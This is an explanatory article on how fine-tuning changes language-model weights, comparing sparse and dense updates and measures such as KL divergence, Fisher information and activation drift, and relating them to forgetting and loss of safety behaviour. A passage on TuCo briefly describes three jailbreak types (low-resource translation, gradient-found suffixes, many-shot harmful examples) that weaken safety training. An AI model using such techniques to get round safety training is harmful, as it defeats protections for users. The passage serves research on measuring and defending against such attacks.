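# Sparse and Dense Weight Updates in Fine-Tuning, and What They Mean for Keeping a Model's Abilities and Alignment

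## What does fine-tuning change in a language model, and when is the change called sparse?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or do better at mathematics, and it works by changing the numbers stored inside the model. Some training methods leave most of these numbers exactly as they were, which researchers call a sparse change, while others change nearly all of them, which is called a dense change. The distinction matters for safety and reliability because fine-tuning often damages things a model could already do, and a sparse change might seem likely to do less damage.

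### Weights, gradient steps and updates

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers stored mostly in large matrices. Small research models have about a hundred million weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more.

Training starts from a loss, a single number that is high when the model does badly on a batch of examples. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up. A gradient step moves each weight a little the other way:

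new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Most practitioners use an optimiser such as Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. A weight with tiny gradients can therefore change about as much as one with large gradients.

A fine-tuning run repeats this step hundreds or thousands of times. The base model is the model before the run, with weights θ0. After the run, the weights are θ1, and the update is the difference, Δθ = θ1 − θ0. The update has one entry per weight and records only the net change, so a weight that changes and later returns to its starting value counts as unchanged.

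For questions about safety, it is more useful to let "base model" mean any model that fine-tuning starts from, though practitioners often reserve the term for a model fresh from pretraining. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that much fine-tuning for applications starts from models that have already had instruction and preference training. Further fine-tuning could weaken the good behavior these models already have.

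### The main kinds of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to raise the probability of given target texts. The loss is the same as in pretraining, the sum of −log P(token | preceding tokens), though developers often count only the answer tokens, not the prompt tokens. The targets may come from human writers or another model, so the model learns to imitate text that it did not necessarily produce.

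Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse. The best-known simple method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For a prompt x with a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r, its loss is

−log σ( β · [ log(π(c|x) / π_ref(c|x)) − log(π(r|x) / π_ref(r|x)) ] )

where π is the model under training, π_ref is a frozen reference copy, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how closely the result stays tied to the reference. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, each measured against the reference. It is only the gap that counts. Lambert notes that DPO can lower the probability of both answers, with the rejected one falling further.

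Reinforcement learning (RL) works from answers that the model itself generates. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, is a good example. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of four sampled answers is correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The gradient step makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. Once a token's probability moves outside a fixed band around its value at the time of sampling, a clipping rule removes the gradient that would push it further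 out. If the four answers are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward supplies no gradient from that prompt.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the model's final number matches the known answer or its code passes a test. RLVR can use GRPO or other RL algorithms.

On-policy data is text sampled from the current version of the model during training. Lambert warns that people who work on preference training also use the term more loosely, for text the same model generated before training began. GRPO's data is on-policy in the strict sense or close to it. SFT and standard DPO usually train on a fixed dataset, some or all of which comes from other models. In on-policy distillation, which falls between imitation and RL, a student model generates its own answers and is trained to match a teacher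 model's probabilities at every token.

Papers use the labels differently. Lambert says DPO is not an RL algorithm, while Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, count it among the seven RL algorithms they examine. Their claims about what "RL" does to the weights are therefore partly about training on fixed data.

### KL divergence

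Many of these methods hold the model near a reference model by means of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The value is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on their order. Take a harmful request that the base model refuses with probability 0.99 and obeys with probability 0.01, and suppose that fine-tuning moves both probabilities to 0.5. With natural logarithms and the fine-tuned model first, the divergence is

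0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ −0.34 + 1.96 ≈ 1.61

With the base model first, it is

0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.68 − 0.04 = 0.64

The first figure puts the fine-tuned model first, so it weights each outcome by how often that model produces it. It is larger because the fine-tuned model now often does something the base model almost never did. RL penalties normally use this order, which Lambert calls the reverse KL. Training then maximises average reward minus β times the divergence, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its reference.

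A KL value describes outputs. It does not reveal how many weights moved, and two models can give identical outputs from quite different weights.

### Forgetting and safety behaviour

Forgetting is a loss of performance on tasks that the base model could do and that the fine-tuning did not target. Researchers detect it with probes, which are tests unrelated to the new task. For example, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small Qwen model on medical exam questions, then checking how well it still predicted Wikipedia text and how many trivia questions it still answered. The sparse method gained 2.5 percentage points on the exam and stayed within roughly one point of the base model on both probes. Ordinary full fine-tuning gained more on the exam but drifted clearly from the base model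 on the probes. The comparison is hard to interpret because the method that forgot less also learned less.

A model may still have knowledge even when its score on a probe drops. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied models that seem to lose old facts as they learn new ones. They found that recall of the old facts can collapse, recover while the model trains only on new facts, and then erode permanently. In a pretrained language model, they restored old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update. They conclude that forgetting combines a reversible loss of access, shared across facts, with a slow erosion of individual facts.

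Safety behaviour is trained behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. It is one part of alignment, and researchers can measure it, for instance as the share of harmful prompts that a model declines. Because it comes from training, later training can weaken it, even unintentionally.

### Sparse, small, low-rank and local

People describe modest-looking updates in at least four ways that are easy to confuse. An update is sparse if few of its entries are nonzero, and small if its norm, or overall size, is low. It is low-rank if each matrix of changes can be built from a few independent patterns, and local if the changes fall only in certain layers or components.

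Mukherjee and colleagues define update sparsity as 1 − (number of changed weights / total number of weights). If 30 weights in 100 change, sparsity is 70%. Counting changed weights requires a tolerance, and the choice of tolerance can affect the measured sparsity considerably.

Rank is where intuition most often goes wrong. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of column-times-row products that add up to it. Here are two possible updates to a 3×3 weight matrix:

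```
       0.1   0    0               0.01  0.01  0.02
A =     0   0.1   0         B =   0.02  0.02  0.04
        0    0   0.1              0.03  0.03  0.06
```

Update A changes three of nine entries, so its sparsity is 67%. No row of A is a combination of the other two, so its rank is 3, the highest possible. Update B changes all nine entries, so its sparsity is zero, but its rank is 1 because it is the column (0.01, 0.02, 0.03) multiplied by the row (1, 1, 2).

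In a larger matrix, a full-rank update can change a smaller fraction of the entries. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, an update to every diagonal entry, and no others, changes only one entry in 4,096 and still has full rank.

Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), a popular method for fine-tuning with less memory, produces updates like B. It freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is the update. At rank 8, the thin matrices for that same layer hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the layer itself, but their product usually changes all 16.8 million entries, so the update is dense. In contrast, the updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured after RL changed few entries but had nearly full rank.

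In machine learning, "sparse" has an older use, for networks in which many of the weights themselves are zero. A sparse update does not make a model sparse in this sense, because the zeros are in the difference between the original and fine-tuned models. Adding A to a matrix with nine non-zero weights, for example, gives another matrix with nine non-zero weights, barring an exact cancellation.

The size of a change is also independent of its sparsity. Moving all nine entries by 0.001 is a small, dense change, while moving one entry by 5 is a large, sparse one. Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, demonstrated both cases on BERT, an early Google language model with 109 million weights in the version they used. They fine-tuned it on a set of language-understanding tasks and compared its attention matrices before and after. Their L1 measure, which adds up the absolute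 changes, gave distances of 0.1 to 3.3 depending on the task, compared with 17 to 20 between two random starting points. The fine-tuned models were very close to the original, but that doesn't imply that any individual weight stayed the same.

Radiya-Dixit and Wang then used training only to choose which pretrained weights to set to zero, leaving the rest unchanged. With 1% to 40% of the weights zeroed, the models did the tasks with little loss in performance. Most of these models were far from the original in L1 distance, even though a majority of their weights had not changed.

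The same paper gives an example of a local update. Freezing the word embeddings, the deepest layers and one type of attention matrix left 60% of the weights to train. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the score fell only from 89.4 to 88.7, within the spread between runs. This update also has a sparsity of at least 40%, because the frozen weights didn't change. That figure doesn't show how the changes were distributed, and they may have been completely dense inside the trained layers.

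### Earlier work, 2020 to 2024

The idea that fine-tuning needs only a few degrees of freedom predates the current interest in sparse updates. Most of the early evidence comes from classification tasks on models with at most a few hundred million weights, so it may not apply to present-day chat and reasoning models.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many free numbers a task requires. They picked a random, fixed way of spreading d numbers across all D weights of a model and trained only the d numbers:

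θ = θ0 + P(z), where z has d entries and θ has D

They then looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, the target is 76.5%. For RoBERTa-Large, a relative of BERT, a d of about 200 was enough on MRPC and about 800 on a much larger set of question pairs. The required d tended to be smaller for larger models, and it fell steadily as pretraining went on.

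This result is about dimensions, and the random projection spreads the d numbers over the whole model, so the update can be dense even when d is 200. Aghajanyan and colleagues note that if each of the d numbers could act only on chosen individual weights, the search would become a search for a sparse solution. They did not run that search, and people who cite the paper as evidence that fine-tuning changes few weights are claiming more than it shows.

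Other researchers trained only chosen weights to save memory and storage. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Ploner and Akbik (2024) compared several such schemes on RoBERTa-base. BitFit trains only the bias terms, the constants a layer adds to its output. Another scheme trains only the weights with the highest Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly each weight affects the model's predictions. A third, diff pruning, fine-tunes all the weights, then resets those that changed least to their original values.

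Selecting weights by their gradients worked barely better than selecting them at random. Averaged over four tasks, full fine-tuning scored 0.943, LoRA 0.935, the best gradient-based selection 0.931 and a random subset of weights 0.930. However, the random subset needed a much higher learning rate, on one task 70 times the rate used for the weights with the largest gradients.

Song, Li and colleagues (2024; preprint December 2023) looked more directly at individual weights in *Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models*. They plotted the gradient for one weight matrix of RoBERTa-Large during fine-tuning, and the largest 1% of the gradient's components accounted for 99% of its total norm. The gradient was far less concentrated when the same network was trained from scratch. They report similar behaviour in the other matrices, and they built a training method that updates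 only the dominant components.

A concentrated gradient need not lead to a sparse update. The other 99% of the gradient components were tiny but not zero, Adam's rescaling enlarges tiny gradients, and different weights can have the largest gradients at different steps.

### The question

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that RL may preserve a model's earlier abilities better than SFT because it updates far fewer weights. If a model's abilities are stored in its weights, it seems natural that leaving more weights unchanged would preserve more of those abilities.

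Even the older work gives reasons to doubt that changing fewer weights preserves more of what a model could do. Ploner and Akbik found that tuning a small subset of weights made models generalise worse to new tasks, and they suspect this is because those few weights must change more drastically. Palit and colleagues brought facts back by removing a direction from each update, which also suggests that counting the changed weights is not enough. How far the weights move, in which directions, and how much the model's outputs depend on them could each matter more than how many change, so the claim needs testing against those alternatives.

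## How can one measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model?

To test whether changing fewer weights does less damage, researchers have to measure both the change and the damage. They compare gradients, stored weights, internal activations and output probabilities. A fine-tuned model can look almost unchanged on one measure and heavily changed on another.

The terms "intervention density" and "distortion" help distinguish the measures, though neither has a standard definition. Intervention density can mean the share of weights that training changes by more than a stated threshold. Distortion can mean how far training moves the model from the base model in its weights, activations or outputs.

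Papers differ in what they mean by "dense", "sparse" and "distortion". In *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026), "dense" and "sparse" intervention refer to the share of output tokens at which a second model steers a frozen one. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) also counts tokens, and reports that steering about 5% to 12% of them recovers most of the gap between some base models and their RL-trained reasoning versions. Neither method changes any weights. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) uses "distortion" for drift in the weights, while *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) uses "feature distortion" for changes in a model's internal representations.

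### Gradients at the starting point

The earliest measure does not require a fine-tuned model at all. Researchers run the base model on a sample of the training data, compute the gradient at θ0, and find the share of the n weights whose gradient exceeds a threshold t:

density = (number of weights with |gᵢ| > t) / n

Density measured with a threshold depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies every gradient entry by ten and raises the density, even though the model and the data are the same. Rescaling the loss doesn't affect concentration, which is the share of the gradient's total size that lies in its largest entries. For one RoBERTa matrix, Song and colleagues found 99% in the top 1% of entries. But concentration depends on whether one measures total size by adding absolute values or squares. If a gradient has the entries 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the largest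 makes up 67% of the sum of absolute values and 95% of the sum of squares.

An averaged gradient also hides whether different training examples act on the same weights. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?*, therefore looked at examples one at a time. They took the absolute gradient entries for each example and divided them by their sum, which gives an allocation qᵢ, the share of example i's gradient that falls on each weight. They then measured how much the allocations differ from their mean q̄:

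D = average over examples of ‖qᵢ − q̄‖²

With two examples and two weights, D is zero if both examples have the allocation (0.9, 0.1). If one has (0.9, 0.1) and the other has (0.1, 0.9), D is 0.32, although each example's gradient is as concentrated as before.

Li and colleagues did 90 fine-tuning runs with three language models and six tasks, and D was positively associated with the gap between training and validation accuracy in every run. Both quantities tend to rise during training, which would explain some of the association, but it stayed positive in 89 of the runs after they removed linear time trends. They think that early training fits patterns many examples share, while later training fits the quirks of individual examples, which involve different weights. In an artificial dataset, raising the share of features private to one example from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the final accuracy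 gap from 0.185 to 0.527.

This is evidence about overfitting. D does not measure distortion, because a model can overfit its training data while staying close to the base model, or move far from it without overfitting.

### Counting the weights that changed

With an explicit tolerance τ, the earlier definition of update sparsity becomes

sparsity = 1 − ‖Δθ‖₀ / n, where ‖Δθ‖₀ is the number of weights with |Δθᵢ| > τ

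*Sparsity Curse* (2026) uses this formula, and *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) tracks sparsity through training at a tolerance of 0.00001. The calculation needs only the two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), not the training data, so Mukherjee and colleagues could apply it to models released by other groups.

The choice of "before" checkpoint matters. Many released models went through pretraining, then SFT, then RL, so comparing the pretrained and final models would mix the effects of SFT and RL. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the stages separately.

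A fixed tolerance treats large and small weights differently. At τ = 0.00001, a weight of 0.000008 that doubles counts as unchanged, while a weight of 2 that moves by a thousandth of one percent counts as changed. An alternative is to store both models in BF16 and ask whether the stored values differ:

BF16-aware sparsity = share of weights with BF16(θ1ᵢ) = BF16(θ0ᵢ)

This amounts to a tolerance that grows with the weight, because BF16 values are further apart as they get larger. Near 0.02, the gap between neighbouring values is about 0.00012, so any change in the stored value exceeds the fixed tolerance. The two definitions mostly differ for weights smaller than about 0.002, or when the checkpoints are stored in a finer format than BF16. The BF16-aware count can also leave out real changes that rounding removed.

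A high sparsity figure shows that most weights ended fine-tuning unchanged, but it doesn't establish that their gradients were zero. Tiny gradients, or gradients that cancel over the run, can also leave a weight where it started. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) describes RL from human feedback as "zeroing out the gradients for most weights", a claim that would need evidence beyond the unchanged weights.

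The count also leaves out the update's direction. *Sparsity Curse* compares two RL-trained models of 7 billion weights and finds that their updates to the same layer are nearly at right angles (orthogonal). Two updates with similar sparsity can therefore have little else in common. This doesn't mean that the two runs learned conflicting things, since unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal.

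### Distance, singular values and rotation

The usual measure of overall size is the L2 norm:

‖Δθ‖ = √(Δθ₁² + Δθ₂² + … + Δθₙ²)

Researchers often divide the norm of the weight change by the norm of the original weights, because a movement of 0.1 matters more in a matrix of small numbers. The norm needs no tolerance, but it can hide a large shift in a few weights. For example, *When RL Fails after SFT* compares a 4-billion-weight model after 2 passes through a set of maths examples with the same model after 32. The longer training moved a small subset of weights very far from the base model, in every layer and type of component. RL afterwards moved the weights much less than SFT had, so it seemed unlikely to undo the drift.

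Neither the count nor the norm takes account of how the entries of a matrix work together. The singular value decomposition does. It writes a matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece of the matrix's singular value decomposition takes the part of the input along a direction v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and outputs the result along a direction u. The principal directions are those with the largest singular values, so the matrix amplifies inputs along the principal v directions most.

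Fine-tuning can change the singular values, rotate the directions, or do both. A simple measure of the change in values is the distance between the old and new lists of singular values, divided by the size of the old list. For rotation, one can take the angle between the old and new principal directions. Here is a case where the measures disagree completely:

```
before =  2  0        after =  1  0
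          0  1                 0  2
```

Both matrices have singular values 2 and 1, so the change in singular values is zero. But the principal direction has turned by 90 degrees, so an input that the first matrix doubled keeps its original size under the second.

The angle between principal directions can also mislead. If fine-tuning changed the entries of a diagonal matrix from 1.001 and 1 to 1 and 1.001, the principal direction would turn by 90 degrees, but the matrix would do almost exactly what it did before. Comparing the leading directions as a group is therefore safer than comparing them one by one.

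Researchers also measure the update's stable rank, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. An update with singular values 1, 0.1 and 0.1 has rank 3 but a stable rank of 1.02, because one direction accounts for nearly all of the change. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* plots stable rank alongside sparsity for an SFT run and an on-policy distillation run. The runs used different datasets and schedules, so the gap between their curves can't be attributed to the training method alone.

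Ren (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, shows how much these spectral measures can disagree with a count of changed weights. Ren's method only sets weights to zero, and it changes fewer than 0.05% of them. Ren compared the changes after RL with those from full fine-tuning on stable rank, drift in the singular values, and overlap with the weights that matter most to the principal directions. On all three, the deletions were closer to full fine-tuning than either random sparse fine-tuning or LoRA, whose updates are dense.

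All measures based on the weights can mislead, because different weights can compute the same thing. In a standard attention layer, a value matrix and then an output matrix transform the information that passes between tokens, with no nonlinear step between them. Doubling every entry of the value matrix and halving every entry of the output matrix therefore leaves the model's outputs unchanged, even though the update has a large norm and a density of 100% within the two matrices.

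### Activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular text. Comparing them requires running the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, and the result depends on the prompts. The most common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the activation vectors before and after fine-tuning point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

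Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, built a measure called Tuning Contribution that works on one prompt at a time. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector. At every layer, Nuti and colleagues give the fine-tuned model's current vector to both the original layer and the fine-tuned layer. The original layer's output is the pretraining component, and the difference between the two outputs is the fine-tuning component. They add up each component over all layers at the last token of the prompt, and define

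TuCo = ‖sum of fine-tuning components‖ / (‖sum of pretraining components‖ + ‖sum of fine-tuning components‖)

If the sums have lengths 1 and 3, for example, TuCo is 0.25. Contributions that point in opposite directions in different layers cancel in the sum, so TuCo can be low even when fine-tuning had a large effect in individual layers.

TuCo varies from prompt to prompt, even though the model's weights stay the same. Nuti and colleagues found that three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, each lowered TuCo in seven open models. One kind translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, another added a string of text found by a gradient search, and the third put many examples of harmful answers before the request. TuCo was also lower when an attack succeeded than when it failed. For a 13-billion-weight Llama model, it separated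 successful from failed attacks with an AUC of 0.87, meaning that a randomly chosen failed attack had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen successful one 87% of the time.

This suggests that some jailbreaks work by weakening the influence of fine-tuning, though the correlation could also come from other features of the prompts. Rescaling the fine-tuning component gives more direct evidence that it affects behaviour. Enlarging the component by 25% made a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model agree with Christian beliefs 24% more, and rescaling raised scores on some tasks in a general-knowledge test by up to 5%.

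People often use activations to find where in a model fine-tuning acts. They usually find that the layers near the output change most, but *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) cautions that this might be because larger gradients reach those layers, not because the new task has a special connection to them. Billa did 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion weights, including transformers and two other kinds of network. In all but one of the standard runs, change was concentrated near the output.

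Billa then rescaled the updates after each optimiser step so that ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ was equal in every layer. Among models of 125 to 350 million weights, the pattern persisted under this control for every tested objective in BERT, OPT and GPT-2, whose blocks run attention first and then a feed-forward network. In Pythia and CodeGen, which run the two in parallel, it persisted only for next-token prediction and collapsed for the other objectives. The difference between the designs narrowed at about 1.3 billion weights. A depth profile from an ordinary run therefore isn't enough to locate a new skill or behaviour, because part of the profile may reflect the size of the steps.

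Activations can also look stable overall while some of their components change. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) used sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, many of which people can interpret. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google chat model, separately on language inference, school mathematics, refusals of harmful requests and software tool use. The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples each and the last had 50. Chopra then compared activations on held-out examples in an early, a middle and a late layer, using a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model.

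The cosine similarity of the raw activations never fell below 0.960. The dictionary features were much less stable, especially in the late layer:

| Training task | Raw activations, layer 22 | Dictionary features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusals | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool use | 0.976 | 0.873 |

(The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for language inference, lower than the 0.557 in its results.)

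The contrast is somewhat less dramatic than it looks. A cosine of 0.960 still reflects a noticeable change in the activation, because it corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, and the part of the new vector at right angles to the old one is 28% as long as the new vector itself. Features in this autoencoder also switch on only above a threshold, so a small shift can flip a feature that was near it. Some of the apparent drift may also arise because the autoencoder was built for the original model and fits the fine-tuned model less well. Comparing the drift with the effect of random shifts of the same length would help to separate these explanations.

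Chopra also concludes that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mostly disrupts early layers, citing 30 flipped features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. The evidence is weak because the method lists ten features for each direction of change that stands out statistically, so the counts reflect only three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22, in a single small model.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) offers some support for the broader claim about features. It found that autoencoders learned more slowly and reconstructed activations less accurately when trained on models after preference training than before it. Preference training seems to have made the activations harder to describe with a fixed number of features, although this doesn't identify any ability the models lost.

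### Output probabilities

For most purposes, the model's output is what matters. To compute the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, researchers need both models' output probabilities and a sample of prompts.

Kullback-Leibler divergence is hard to interpret without reference values. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measured it for 66 pairs of fine-tuned and base models. The median was 0.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.95 for random pairs of models of the same type and 2.2 for models of different types. By this measure, a typical fine-tuned model is closer to its base model than to other models of the same type, but still far from identical to it.

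A limit on KL also limits how much any scored behaviour can change. Suppose a judge scores each answer between 0 and 1, for example on whether it is unsafe. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that if the average KL is at most κ, the average score can change by at most √(κ/2). If κ = 0.02, the rate of unsafe answers can rise by at most 10 percentage points. The limit is loose when the divergence is large. In the earlier example, refusals dropped by 49 points, from 99% to 50%, but the KL with the fine-tuned model first was 1.61, which would have allowed a drop of 90 points.

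The guarantee covers only the prompts and contexts measured. In the same paper, the KL penalty during training applied to a different context from plain chat, so it gives no bound for plain chat. Averages can also hide rare changes. If 999 prompts in 1,000 show no change and one has a KL of 1.61, the average is 0.0016, even if that one prompt is the dangerous request.

Comparing outputs on unrelated text can still reveal some hidden changes. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the logits (the scores a model turns into probabilities) of the original and fine-tuned models and looks for tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. In models with implanted biases, it found more than a third of the biases without asking questions aimed at them.

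### From a change in weights to a change in outputs

For small updates, there is a formula that links the movement of the weights to the KL divergence. Take a prompt and a possible answer y. Let s be the gradient of log p(y) with respect to the weights at θ0, and let H be its matrix of second derivatives. Then

log p_new(y) ≈ log p_base(y) + sᵀΔθ + ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ

The KL divergence with the base model first is the average of log p_base(y) − log p_new(y) over answers that the base model generates. Writing E for that average,

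KL ≈ −E[s]ᵀΔθ − ½ ΔθᵀE[H]Δθ

The first term vanishes. Since s = ∇p/p, its average is Σ p·(∇p/p) = ∇Σp, and the probabilities always add up to 1, so this is zero. Differentiating E[s] = 0 once more gives E[H] = −E[ssᵀ]. The matrix E[ssᵀ], averaged over prompts as well, is the Fisher information F, and so

KL ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

The leading term is the same when the fine-tuned model comes first in the KL divergence. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* notes that training can move the weights far in directions where F is small without adding much KL.

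For a model with 7 billion weights, F would have 49 quintillion entries. In practice researchers usually keep only the diagonal, one value Fᵢ per weight, and use KL ≈ ½ Σ FᵢΔθᵢ². Imagine a model with six weights whose Fisher values are 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, with nothing off the diagonal:

| Update | Density | Sum of absolute changes | L2 norm | Approximate KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight moves by 0.6 | 1/6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.8 |
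| Second weight moves by 0.6 | 1/6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| All six weights move by 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.075 |

The first two updates have the same density, total movement and norm, but the first changes the outputs ten times as much as the second. The dense update changes them least, 1/24 as much as the first. A larger dense update can change them more than either, since moving all six weights by 0.6 would give a KL of 2.7. Density alone therefore doesn't determine distortion, which also depends on how far each weight moves and how sensitive the outputs are to that weight.

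A KL of 1.8 is too large for a formula that assumes small updates. Dividing every movement by ten reduces the three KL values to 0.018, 0.0018 and 0.00075 and leaves the densities and the ranking unchanged.

### Where the approximation fails

In the earlier example of a model that refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, suppose one weight directly sets the log-odds of refusal. Its Fisher value is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. If the refusal rate falls to 98.9%, the formula gives a KL of 0.000046, close to the exact value of 0.000047 with the base model first. If it falls to 50%, the formula gives 0.10, but the exact value is 0.64 with the base model first and 1.61 with the fine-tuned model first. The weight has a low Fisher value because the base model's probability of refusing is close to 1. A measure based on local sensitivity can therefore badly underestimate the loss of a firmly trained refusal.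 *CRAFT* (2026), which uses the same expansion for continual learning, accordingly gives no guarantee for large updates.

Dropping the off-diagonal entries causes another kind of error. Suppose the outputs depend only on the sum of two weights, so that all four entries of F are 1. Moving one weight up by 0.6 and the other down by 0.6 leaves the outputs unchanged, so the KL is 0, but the diagonal formula gives 0.36. If both weights move up by 0.6, the formula with the full matrix gives 0.72, while the diagonal formula still gives 0.36.

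The change is harder to measure over a whole answer, because a different early token changes the context for every later one. For a method that steers activations, *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares the exact gradient of the KL over a sequence with a Fisher-based substitute. The two differ because the substitute uses the original model's Fisher matrix, even though the matrix changes as steering takes effect, and because it omits each token's effect on the KL at later positions.

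In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) measured how quickly the Fisher matrix changes during RL. They estimated its diagonal for a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model from the model's own answers to 800 maths problems, then repeated the measurement during 1,000 steps of training. Between 71% and 78% of the weights that started with the highest Fisher values were still in the top group at later checkpoints, but the average Fisher value per token fell by about half within 250 steps. So in this one setting, the starting values remained a fair guide to which weights were sensitive, but a poorer guide to how sensitive they were.

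### Why sparse gradients can fall on sensitive weights

Zhang and colleagues also prove a connection between Fisher information and the gradient. For SFT, RL and on-policy distillation, the expected gradient of each weight satisfies

|gᵢ| ≤ c · √Fᵢ

where c depends on the training signal. In RL, c is larger when rewards vary more between answers to the same prompt. In SFT, it grows with the mismatch between the target texts and what the model would write itself. The proof writes the gradient as an average of the training signal times the weight's effect on log-probability, and then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A weight with low Fisher information must therefore have a small expected gradient, as long as c stays moderate.

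Many weights have low Fisher values because raising the scores of all likely next tokens by the same amount doesn't change their relative probabilities. After "She drank a cup of", for example, a weight that makes every drink more likely has little effect on the choice between "tea" and "coffee". Zhang and colleagues show that the Fisher value at each token equals the variance, across possible next tokens, of the weight's effect on their scores. When next tokens were weighted by the model's own probabilities, this variance averaged only 16% of what it would be if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely, and the share fell to 4% by the end of training.

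The bound applies to a single step and does not account for how noise and the optimiser's effects add up over a run, but the experiments suggest that it is useful in practice. Before RL training, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher values included 47.4% of the 1% with the largest gradients, where a random choice would include 1%. When Zhang and colleagues trained only the top 0.1% of weights by Fisher value, the model achieved 85% of the gain from full training on a maths test, far more than when they trained randomly chosen weights.

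Sparsity alone may not make a change safe, because choosing weights by gradient or by Fisher value tends to select the weights whose movement changes the outputs most. A random selection tends to pick insensitive weights, which have to move further to have an effect. This may be why Ploner and Akbik needed such high learning rates for their random subsets.

*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) shows that training very few weights can greatly change a model's behaviour. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights scored 15.4% on a set of maths problems, and finished its reasoning within 4,096 tokens in only one or two answers in 500. Syed fine-tuned only the weights with the largest gradients, using between 140 (about 0.00002% of the model) and 139,750 of them, and accuracy rose to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave 16.3%. Much of the gain probably came from the model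 finishing more of its answers. The edits worked largely by adding what amounts to a constant vector to the activations in each of the first three layers, so they affected the processing of every token.

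## Which training methods change few weights, and where do the changes fall?

In most of the models researchers have compared, reinforcement learning (RL) left the majority of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed nearly all of them. On-policy distillation looks more like RL. However, a few RL runs changed almost as many weights as SFT did, and most of the compared runs also differed in data, length or learning rate.

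### How many weights change

Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten released models with the checkpoints from which their RL or preference training started. The models were trained with seven algorithms. PPO, GRPO and PRIME learn from answers that the model writes during training, while DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO learn from fixed sets of better and worse answers. Counting only differences larger than 0.00001, they found that this training had changed 4% to 31.5% of each model's weights (5% to 30% in the paper's abstract). The SFT stages they examined had changed 85% to 94%.

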